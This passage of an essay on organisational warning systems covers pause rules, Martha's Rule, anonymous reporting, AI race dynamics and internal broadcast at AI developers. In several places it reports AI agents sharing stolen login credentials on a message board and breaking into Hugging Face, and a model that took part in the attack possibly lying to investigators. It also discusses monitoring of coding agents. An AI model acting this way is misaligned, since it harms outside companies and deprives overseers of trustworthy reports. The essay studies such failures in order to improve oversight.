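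Chen and colleagues calculated that, among hospitals with teams, the event rate fell by a further 0.59 per 1,000 admissions for each extra event per 1,000 at the start. Some of this is probably chance. The starting rates covered only two months, and hospitals tend to improve after two unusually bad months and get worse after two unusually good ones. The four team hospitals with the lowest starting rates all got worse. The hospitals without teams showed no such straight-line pattern, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation, but only one of them had started above 10 per 1,000. A conventional analysis that split hospitals into high and low starting rates found no significant benefit from teams on the main outcome in either group.

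Later studies are more favourable but less rigorous. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports fewer deaths among surgical patients at a hospital that had prepared its staff for a year. The hospital's team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, compared with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) uses government records from Melbourne and links the teams to lower mortality after two years, much longer than MERIT lasted.

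Hospitals may have been improving for other reasons, though. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* tracked some of the MERIT hospitals afterwards. The share of intensive care admissions due to cardiac arrest tended to fall in hospitals both with and without teams. The teams may well help if staff use them often and for long enough, but the best trial does not show it.

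### Martha's Rule

England is now extending the right to call for help to patients and their families. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can ask a different clinical team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

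By July 2026 they had made 19,177 calls, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026). Of these, 5,660 concerned a deteriorating patient. The reviews led to 749 transfers to intensive or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment. About 18% of calls therefore changed the care of a deteriorating patient, well above the 6.6% in the invented example.

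Many of the other calls were useful too, so anyone who counts them all as false alarms will underestimate what the calls achieve. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration. More than a third raised another clinical matter, such as a delayed test, and about as many concerned poor communication.

In the same figures, up to March 2026, 60% of calls from staff concerned real deterioration, compared with 29% from families and 20% from patients. Accepting calls only from staff would have roughly doubled the share that were right, but it would also have excluded 3,183 of the 4,336 calls about deteriorating patients (73%).

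The calls are becoming less accurate as they become more common. In NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025), 41% of calls involved deterioration. Comparing the totals for March and July 2026 suggests that only about 23% of the calls added between those months did. But the number of calls involving deterioration rose from about 207 a month in the first eleven months to about 331 a month in the last four, partly because more hospitals had joined.

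Alarm fatigue does not look like a serious threat yet. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July under a scheme covering 221 hospital sites. That is an average of fewer than two calls a week per site, and a needless call usually leads only to a review.

Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. In 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score, the score was too low to trigger a review. This suggests that families notice things the measurements miss, but the figure probably overstates how often, because relatives have less reason to call when the score is high enough that staff should already be responding.

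These figures don't measure how many lives the scheme has saved, because some of the patients would have received the same treatment without a call. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes an interim evaluation at three hospitals, where patients, families and staff felt the scheme gave them more of a voice. A national evaluation of outcomes and staffing is still to come.

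### Checking before stopping

Toyota's team leader and the hospital reviewer both provide an option between stopping work and doing nothing. An inexpensive check can bring a large benefit. In the earlier example, 70 of the 1,060 reports are true. Suppose a check costs a twentieth as much as a pause, detects 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false reports. The table compares checking first with pausing on every report and with waiting for a second observer as reliable as the first. It assumes no harm occurs during the check or the wait, and gives the net benefit as a multiple of the cost of one pause.

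| Response | Dangers caught, of 70 | Needless pauses | Net benefit if harm is 50 times the cost | Net benefit if harm is 500 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on every report | 70 | 990 | 2,440 | 33,940 |
| Check first, and pause if the check confirms the report | 63 | 99 | 2,935 | 31,285 |
| Pause only after a second report | 49 | 99 | 2,302 | 24,352 |

When a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a pause, checking first is best, because it avoids nine tenths of the needless pauses and misses only seven dangers. Once a missed danger does more than about 121 times as much harm, those seven misses outweigh the pauses avoided, and stopping for every report is better.

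Any danger also continues while a report is being checked. An organisation can instead pause work briefly, check the report during the pause, and extend the pause only if the check confirms the report. If a brief pause is a tenth as disruptive as a full one, pausing for all 1,060 reports adds as much disruption as 106 full pauses. If the harm from each danger is 50 times as bad as a full pause, the brief pauses are worthwhile if they prevent at least three of the 63 detectable dangers from doing their damage during the check. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses the order, allowing up to half an hour of investigation before the pause.

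An organisation can extend a pause in steps. Suppose staff can clear 80% of false reports in half an hour, another 15% in four hours and the last 5% in 24 hours. If work stops only until each report is cleared, the average pause is 2.2 hours, compared with 24 hours if every report stops work for a day. A short pause may run out while everybody is still unsure, so work should stay stopped at the end of each step unless a named person gives a reason to restart it.

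### Waiting for a second report

Many people would rather not be the first to complain. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed letting a victim of sexual harassment give a complaint to a trusted intermediary, called an escrow agent, who would pass it on only after receiving at least one more complaint about the same person. Nobody would have to come forward alone, and whoever received the complaints would have stronger evidence. Ayres and Unkovic also discussed using the method for whistleblowing.

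An escrow may encourage reports that people would otherwise never make, but it cannot produce a second witness when there is only one. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) found that this was a serious problem at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. When a supervisor had threatened at least one of the workers surveyed on a team, there was only a 17% chance that another surveyed worker on that team had also been threatened. The equivalent figures were 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. A rule requiring two victims from the same team would therefore miss most cases even if every victim complained. The survey covered about seven workers per team on average, so surveying more might have found more matches.

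How soon the harm will arrive matters as much as the number of witnesses. Suppose matching reports arrive at random, on average one every ten days. If the harm is a month away, the chance that a match arrives in time is 95%. If it is a day away, the chance is about 10%, and if it is an hour away, about 0.4%. Waiting for a match may therefore be reasonable when bad behaviour develops over months, but it is a terrible way to handle an ammonia leak or an AI agent copying passwords.

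An escrow can still be useful as a record of earlier reports. Someone holding a late-May report of OpenAI's message board could have matched it to the on-call staff's discovery two weeks before the break-in. For fast-moving dangers, the intermediary should pass on the observation at once so that somebody can check it, and withhold only the reporter's name.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes alarms that depend on matching events at more than one company. One would go off if the same kind of jailbreak, a trick for getting round an AI model's safeguards, worked on models from two or more developers within a set period. Another would go off if several developers crossed a dangerous capability threshold at about the same time. These alarms could reveal an industry-wide weakness that no single company would recognise. But the developer with the most advanced model will often meet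 a new danger before any other developer does, so these alarms can only supplement each company's own.

### Hiding a true report among false ones

Another way to protect a lone reporter is to add false reports on purpose. In the *randomised response* method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, a person might roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a one or a two, and tell the truth otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an accusation. But frightened people can ignore the die and say "no".

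Boudreau and colleagues used a version they call hard garbling, which does not depend on the worker following the instructions. Their survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two of the manufacturer's plants, randomly assigning them to different kinds of questioning. Among those questioned in the ordinary way, 9.9% said their supervisor had threatened them, 1.8% reported sexual harassment and 1.5% reported physical harassment. Hard garbling raised these rates by 45%, 271% and 290% respectively, after allowing for the automatic complaints. Friendly conversation beforehand and leaving out the name of the worker's team had no significant effect.

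The correction is simple. If a share g of answers automatically become "yes" and a share λ of all recorded answers are "yes", the share of people who meant to say yes is

(λ − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose an AI developer asks 1,000 employees whether they have held back a safety concern, and automatically records exactly 200 of them as "yes" whatever they answer. If 216 recorded answers are "yes", then 16 of the other 800 employees said yes, so the estimate is 2% of employees. If the survey instead gave each person a separate 20% chance of an automatic "yes", the number of automatic answers would typically vary by about 13 either way, nearly as much as the 16 extra answers. Boudreau and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the number, although this gives workers a little less protection if the data leak.

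The method works well for estimating how common a problem is, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop a particular piece of work. In this example, only about 20 of the 216 people recorded as "yes" have a concern. An organisation that paused work for every "yes" would create false alarms. It would do better to use the result to decide whether its ordinary reporting channels need repair.

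### Pausing while a rival continues

A company in a race seems to have much more to lose from a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down alone, and are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

The pause rule shows why a developer might continue when everyone would be better off if it stopped. In the earlier example, the report leaves a 6.6% chance of danger, and the harm would be 50 times the cost of pausing. If the developer would suffer only a fifth of that harm, its expected benefit from pausing is 0.66 times the cost, so it continues. If falling behind a rival also doubles the developer's cost of pausing, it will not stop until the chance of danger reaches 20%, although 2% would be enough to justify a pause for society as a whole.

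Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same problem over a period of rapid AI progress. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's illustration, three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, but a common limit on the share of effort going into research would extend it to 69 months. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference suggests how far a developer's own judgement about pausing could differ from what is best for the public.

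Competitors in a race find each other's warnings harder to believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, both can get stuck with such high thresholds for acting, for fear of losing their position, that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. If a developer shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival also suspects a trick to slow it down. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

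This result is theoretical and does not show that any company has set its thresholds this way. It suggests a remedy: let rivals, or an evaluator both sides trust, repeat the test. The developers could also agree on a threshold before either has a warning, when neither knows which of them the threshold will slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster would not change the race much unless it also changed what developers stood to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for damage. OpenAI's two-week training pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence against this. But the Hugging Face break-in brought investigations and bad publicity, which may have changed OpenAI's incentives, and in that case its response would fit the prediction.

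### The figures AI developers would need

AI developers could settle much of this argument with records of their own alerts. For each type of alert or employee report, they would need to know how many they received, how many led to a pause, how long each pause lasted and what the investigation found. The cost of a pause should include idle computers and delayed releases. If one in every 200 pauses uncovered a real danger, pausing would be worthwhile only if the harm avoided was more than 200 times the average cost of a pause. The harm could quite plausibly be that large if a half-hour pause might prevent an attack on another company.

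To find dangers that staff wrongly dismissed, investigators would have to examine a random sample of the alerts that did not lead to a pause, as well as the records of pauses. If they examined 300 of these alerts closely and found no real danger, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed alerts were dangerous. That would be reassuring if a disaster would be 50 times as bad as a pause. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, they would need to examine about 3,000 and find no real danger. The investigators should not be the people who dismissed the alerts, because those people may repeat their mistakes.

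To measure fatigue, a company could occasionally insert a realistic test alert and time the response. It could compare teams that had recently dealt with many false alarms with teams that had dealt with few. Busy teams might be slow for other reasons, so randomly choosing which teams receive extra test alerts would be better. If those teams became slower or began to miss alerts, the company could estimate F, the later harm from each false alarm, and add it to the cost of a pause.

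## Does telling the whole staff help? Internal broadcast at AI developers

A rule for pausing work is useful only once a report reaches someone who can apply it. Internal broadcast lets a worried engineer send a message to thousands of colleagues in seconds without asking a manager, but reading it still takes time. If 3,000 people spend a minute each on one message, they use 50 working hours in total.

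The fullest first-hand description of workplace chat at an AI developer is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, when it had a little over 1,000 staff, and left about a year later, when it had more than 3,000. Everything ran on Slack, and he received about ten emails while he was there. Senior executives regularly joined the conversations. He found Slack "incredibly distracting" for anyone who did not organise their channels and notifications, but workable for people who did. OpenAI was also very secretive. It had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

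That is one engineer's view, mostly from a product team, and OpenAI has grown a lot since. Less is public about its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used Slack to address the whole staff. WIRED obtained one such message, from July 2025, about investment from Gulf states. Most of what outsiders know about internal chat at Google DeepMind concerns its parent company, Google, whose records have come out in lawsuits. Meta's internal discussions are much better known because an employee copied them.

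### The case for telling everyone

A message to the whole staff skips every relay. In the earlier example, three relays in series lost about half of the true warnings meant for the director. If those warnings were posted in the company's chat instead, a director who reads it could see all of them.

Broadcast can also bring together parts of a warning that different people hold. Suppose two engineers on different teams each notice half of the same problem. If each tells one of 20 team leaders, chosen at random, the chance that the same leader hears both halves is only 5%. If both engineers post in a channel with 500 members, each of whom reads a random tenth of the messages, about five people will read both halves, and the chance that nobody does is under 1%. OpenAI's agents benefited from a message board in much this way before they broke into Hugging Face. One agent posted login credentials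 it had found, and others used them.

Leaders will also find it hard to say that nobody told them about a problem if their own replies appear under the warning. Unlike a remark in a corridor, a post records who wrote it and when, which an inquiry can check.

Speaking up in public may encourage others, too. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports an experiment and a study of employees' daily experiences in which people who saw a coworker raise ideas or concerns tended to feel inspired and speak up themselves. If fear keeps several people quiet about the same danger, the first post could prompt the others to speak.

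### Available, read and answered

Broadcast makes a message *available* to a great many people, meaning that they could open it, but does not ensure that anyone *reads* it or *has to answer* it. Somebody has to answer only if answering is that person's job.

If a warning is posted in a channel with 3,000 members and 5% of them read it, 150 people will see it, of whom perhaps three know enough to judge it. If each of those three has a 20% chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one does is 49%. A single on-call employee who answers 90% of pages would be far more reliable, although after an accident everyone would say that the whole company had known about the warning in the channel.

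Research in ordinary workplaces also suggests that it matters whom people tell. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of North American credit unions (cooperative banks). Units were more effective when people brought problems and ideas to the unit's leader, who could usually act on them, and less effective when employees spoke up more to coworkers who had little power to change anything.

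Causation could partly run the other way. Staff in a badly run unit have more to complain about, and may turn to one another because their manager has stopped listening. Coworkers at an AI developer may also be able to fix a problem themselves, which bank staff often can't. Still, the study is a reason not to treat busy discussion among colleagues as a sign that warnings are reaching the people who must act.

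### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of those who sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only 10% did.

The smoke was ambiguous, and it looked harmless because the other two stayed calm. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. If each had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%.

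An unanswered warning in a chat channel can reassure people the way two calm companions would. Readers may take the silence to mean that 200 colleagues have looked at the warning and found nothing wrong, when perhaps only six have opened it.

A second experiment is closer to chat, because the participants could not see one another. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let each participant overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among people who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. If five people had really been listening, each with an independent 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance of at least one report would have been 84%, about the same as with a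 single listener.

Studies of real emergencies are more encouraging. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a review of earlier experiments in which the bystander effect disappeared or even reversed in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also cites a study of security camera footage from three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten violent or aggressive incidents. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, larger groups of bystanders who coordinate are better at calming a fight.

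However, a fight is easy to recognise. Most warning signals at an AI developer are ambiguous, like the smoke, which might have been steam. Colleagues would probably rush to help if someone posted that agents were inside another company's servers, but a post about odd files in a package store could easily go unanswered.

Researchers have also found the bystander effect in workplaces. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that employees are less willing to tell managers about a problem if they think their colleagues already know. Three studies supported this: a survey of 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, and experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults (Maryland Smith, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The result held after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would help,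 so fear and a sense of futility can't fully explain it.

A fall in each person's willingness to speak up need not harm the organisation, which usually needs only one person to do so. If ten people know about a danger and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Telling more people therefore raises the chance of a report unless each person's willingness falls fast enough to offset the larger number.

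### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied this question in 1985 with a model called the *volunteer's dilemma*. Everyone in a group of n people gains a benefit B if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts loses an amount C, so each would rather somebody else did it.

One person alone will act whenever B is greater than C. In a larger group where nobody knows who will act, people settle into a pattern in which each is equally well off acting or waiting. Let q be the chance that any one person does nothing. Acting brings B − C for certain. Waiting brings B unless all the others do nothing too, so

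B − C = B × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = C/B. The chance that nobody at all acts is therefore

qⁿ = (C/B)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

The table shows the results if acting costs a fifth of its benefit to each person.

| People who know | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% |

In this model, telling more people lowers the chance that anyone acts, because each person's willingness to act falls fast enough to outweigh the larger number of people. Most of the drop occurs within the first ten people, and adding another 990 makes little difference.

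In the model, people are identical and cannot talk to each other, which is untrue of a chat channel. An engineer can write "I'm on it", and the others then know that someone is responding. The mathematical argument for a named owner is that the group does much better if everybody knows in advance whose job it is, because that person cannot expect someone else to step in.

Making it easier to act also helps. If the burden of acting is a hundredth of the benefit, the chance that none of ten people acts falls from 17% to 0.6%. A button under each message that pages the on-call engineer would make it about that easy to pass on a warning, but no easier to persuade an unwilling director to stop a training run.

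### When the first replies settle the matter

People who do answer may copy one another. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described *information cascades*, in which people sensibly ignore what they themselves know because of what others have already said. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose a strange sign is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Engineers look into it and post their verdicts one after another, and each engineer's own check is right 70% of the time. If the first two say "harmless", the third should agree even if their own check suggested danger, because two checks outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred replies saying "harmless" contain no more evidence than the first two.

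The first two verdicts are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the same odds apply to the next two. The thread therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 25 engineers gave their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Real replies often include reasons, and one engineer with a convincing log file can overturn many earlier verdicts. But most strange signs are harmless, so people usually favour the harmless explanation at first. A simple precaution is to collect the first few opinions privately and then post them all together.

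Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had read about only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups did, although the members together had all the information.

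Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact only one of them knows has a 30% chance. At an AI developer, everyone might discuss last night's outage while the one person who saw something odd the week before says nothing. Chat has an advantage over a meeting because people can search old messages later, if they think to look.

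### Facebook's Workplace

Facebook, now called Meta, is the best-documented precedent. Its staff used Workplace, an internal version of Facebook with discussion groups often open to the entire company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including many of these discussions. Her lawyers gave copies to Congress, which news organisations including NPR (2021) reviewed.

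On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked the US Capitol after groups on Facebook had spent weeks spreading the false claim that Donald Trump had won the election. During the attack, Facebook employees criticised the company on an internal board. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) quotes one employee as writing, "We've been fueling this fire for a long time." Some employees addressed their remarks to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. According to Nieman Lab, another employee wrote that staff had for years been reading farewell posts from respected colleagues who were leaving because the company did too little. Many people had therefore read these warnings.

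Facebook's managers held emergency meetings that day. They limited how fast some videos could spread, and the company suspended Trump for 24 hours, which several employees called too little, too late. The attack was reason enough for these steps, so they are weak evidence that the posts had any influence. The company also froze some of the comments, according to Fox Business' *Facebook tried to stop employees from discussing Trump, Capitol violence*. Facebook said more than 40 teams had worked on preparing for the election, and that it had adjusted its measures as the signals changed.

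A month earlier, Facebook had broken up Civic Integrity, a team of 300 that monitored misuse of the site around elections, and moved its members elsewhere. Employees could still post warnings, but Facebook no longer had a single team whose job was to deal with them.

The open discussions also failed to bring the fragments together in time. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* quotes an internal report in which Facebook admitted that it had judged each group and page individually, and recognised only after the attack that they formed "a cohesive movement". Riley notes that few people at the company, including its crisis managers, had expected violence. The staff had given many general warnings about misinformation, but a manager can't work out from a general warning what to do on a particular day.

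Facebook then limited employees' access to internal discussions. The employees who wrote its report on the Capitol insurrection had posted it on the internal message board, but many of their colleagues lost access after BuzzFeed revealed that it existed, according to MediaPost's *BuzzFeed Publishes Internal Facebook Report On Capitol Insurrection*. In October 2021, after Haugen's disclosures, the company restricted groups that discussed platform safety and elections, as Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups* reports. An engineering director told staff that leaks were "often taken out of context", according to The Independent.

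A new Facebook system called the Integrity Umbrella limited some documents and tools to about 6,000 people, when previously all 68,000 employees could see them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook becomes more secretive in wake of leaks*. The system would not have stopped Haugen's leak, because she had worked in the integrity division.

The leaks continued. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained to staff that everything he said leaked. It also reports that a memo threatening to dismiss leakers then leaked. Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking the following month, according to Gazetteer SF.

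Facebook's experience supports the claim that internal broadcast makes it hard for leaders to deny what they were told. But journalists and members of Congress benefited most from the record. This gave leaders a strong incentive to close the groups, so employees who spoke frankly in 2020 may have made it harder for their colleagues to do so in 2022.

### Reasons for secrecy

AI developers also have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, including the risk of theft. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, and stole details of its designs. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and did not seem to work for a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI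 employee, argued that a state such as China could have done the same.

A thief who steals one employee's password can read everything that employee can. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets into a channel is 3% with 30 members and 95% with 3,000. Safety warnings are especially sensitive because a detailed post about how a model evades monitoring would also help someone who wanted to evade monitoring.

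Companies therefore restrict access to their most valuable projects. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing a model called o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. This protects the design, but an engineer outside the project won't see information that would reveal a problem if combined with what they already know. Someone with access to several restricted projects has to look for these connections instead.

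Employees also know that outsiders may eventually read what they write. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in an internal farewell message that his team felt pressure to act as an advocate for the company. WIRED reported on his message and the Slack response from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In April 2026 The New Yorker drew on secret memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while working at the company, as Tech Brew reports.

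Courts can force companies to hand over messages as well. Google used to delete many employee chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. In 2023 a federal judge found that it had deleted chats it should have kept for a lawsuit by the games company Epic. Automatic deletion leaves fewer old messages to embarrass a company, but when two messages together would reveal a problem, it also destroys the first if the second arrives more than a day later. Training staff to avoid certain words, as GM did, keeps the messages but makes them harder to understand.

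A company can reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy by telling all staff that a warning exists while restricting the details. It might post only that agents in a certain test are communicating without permission, along with the name of the person handling it, and keep the evidence in a restricted file. Colleagues who have seen something similar would know whom to contact, and a thief or journalist who saw the post would learn much less than from the full evidence.

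### Letting AI read the channels

An AI system can read everything in a large company's chat, which no person can do. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many of the company's employees connect ChatGPT to Slack. He added that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression, but it suggests that staff may be slower to respond to a warning if it comes from a machine.

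There is better evidence that AI can sort large volumes of other material. According to AINews, OpenAI used a model to monitor its internal coding agents, and it reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months. It flagged about 1,000 conversations for people to review, many of them deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in 10,000, few enough for people to handle. But this count doesn't measure how many dangerous sessions the monitor missed, and logs of agents' actions are quite different from hesitant messages between colleagues.

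Using AI to find employees' warnings, link related ones and send them to the right person is still mostly a proposal. The main difficulty is that real warnings are rare. Suppose staff post 50,000 messages a day, five of which contain a real warning, and the system flags 90% of the real warnings and 0.5% of the ordinary messages. It will flag four or five real warnings a day and about 250 false ones. If it posts them all in a shared channel, people will soon mute the channel. To reduce the false ones to 25 a day, it would have to flag only 0.05% of ordinary messages.

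A system that summarises messages is also a new relay. A manager who reads only the summary will not see what the system leaves out, and an uncertain remark from a junior engineer is the sort of thing it is likely to omit. AI should therefore add routes for warnings without replacing existing ones. It could page someone about an unanswered post, but it should not be able to close or hide reports.

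This matters most when the warning is about the AI itself. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the agents' records, although that model had taken part in the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them as saying they could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. They noticed no specific lies, but were not confident they would have noticed any.

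### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Employees had circulated the statement among themselves before publication, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, and that it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

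No employee could have solved this problem by warning a manager, because each company is afraid to slow down alone.

Many employees may have had the same worry without knowing how many others shared it. Each of them could have learned from a private survey that most colleagues agreed, but not whether those colleagues knew that too. A public list of names creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing.

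Signing together also makes retaliation less likely for each person. If a company were willing to dismiss ten people over such a letter, each of ten signatories could expect to be dismissed, but each of 350 would have less than a 3% chance. Even so, 267 of the first day's 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. Some may have feared their employer, and others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

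More than 1,200 people signed the letter within about a day, and Platformer later put the total at nearly 1,400. An estimate in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) compares the number of early signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
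| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Little can be inferred from these shares about what the other employees think, since some will have disagreed and others may not have seen the letter in time. The signatories did not all agree either. The Decoder describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because they thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

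OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea almost immediately. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The companies could easily agree because the letter asked the government to act and did not require them to change anything. An earlier letter, signed by nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees, made a harder demand. It urged their own companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

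A petition suits a concern that many people share and that will still matter in a month. It would be of little use to someone who had just seen agents exchanging messages, because few others could confirm it and the harm might occur before anyone else signed.

### Broadcast with an owner

Broadcast is most useful when one named person has to answer the post and everyone else can add to it. In the ammonia warehouse, the technician could report the smell in a site-wide channel that also phones the shift supervisor, whose acknowledgement would appear under the post. A colleague at the other end of the building who had noticed falling pressure could report that in the same thread, giving the supervisor two independent reports.

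The rest of the staff can also check on the owner. If everyone knows that an acknowledgement is due within ten minutes, anyone who notices that it is late can press a button to page the next manager. The volunteer's dilemma is much less serious here, because pressing the button has almost no downside and the system pages the manager anyway if nobody does.

Some warnings should not start with a broadcast. Someone who fears retaliation needs a confidential channel, and a report that would help an attacker should go through a restricted one. In an emergency, a technician should phone first and post afterwards. The audience should also be as small as the purpose allows. If a message takes a minute to read, sending it to 3,000 people uses 50 hours of working time. Sending it to 100 specialists uses less than two hours, and they are more likely to recognise a match.

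An AI developer could test this with the same kind of planted alerts it would use to measure fatigue. It would randomly assign each alert to an open channel, a named owner or both. For some alerts, it would give half the evidence to each of two teams, to find out whether broadcast brings the pieces together. It would measure how often somebody made the right decision, how quickly, and how many hours of reading it took.

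The company would need about 80 test warnings for each route, or 240 in all, to distinguish reliably between a route that works 60% of the time and one that works 80%. At five a week, the test would take 48 weeks. If warning the owner alone worked as well as warning both the owner and the channel, even when the evidence was divided, the company could make its safety channels more private without losing warnings. If warning both worked much better, closing those channels after a leak would make the company less safe.
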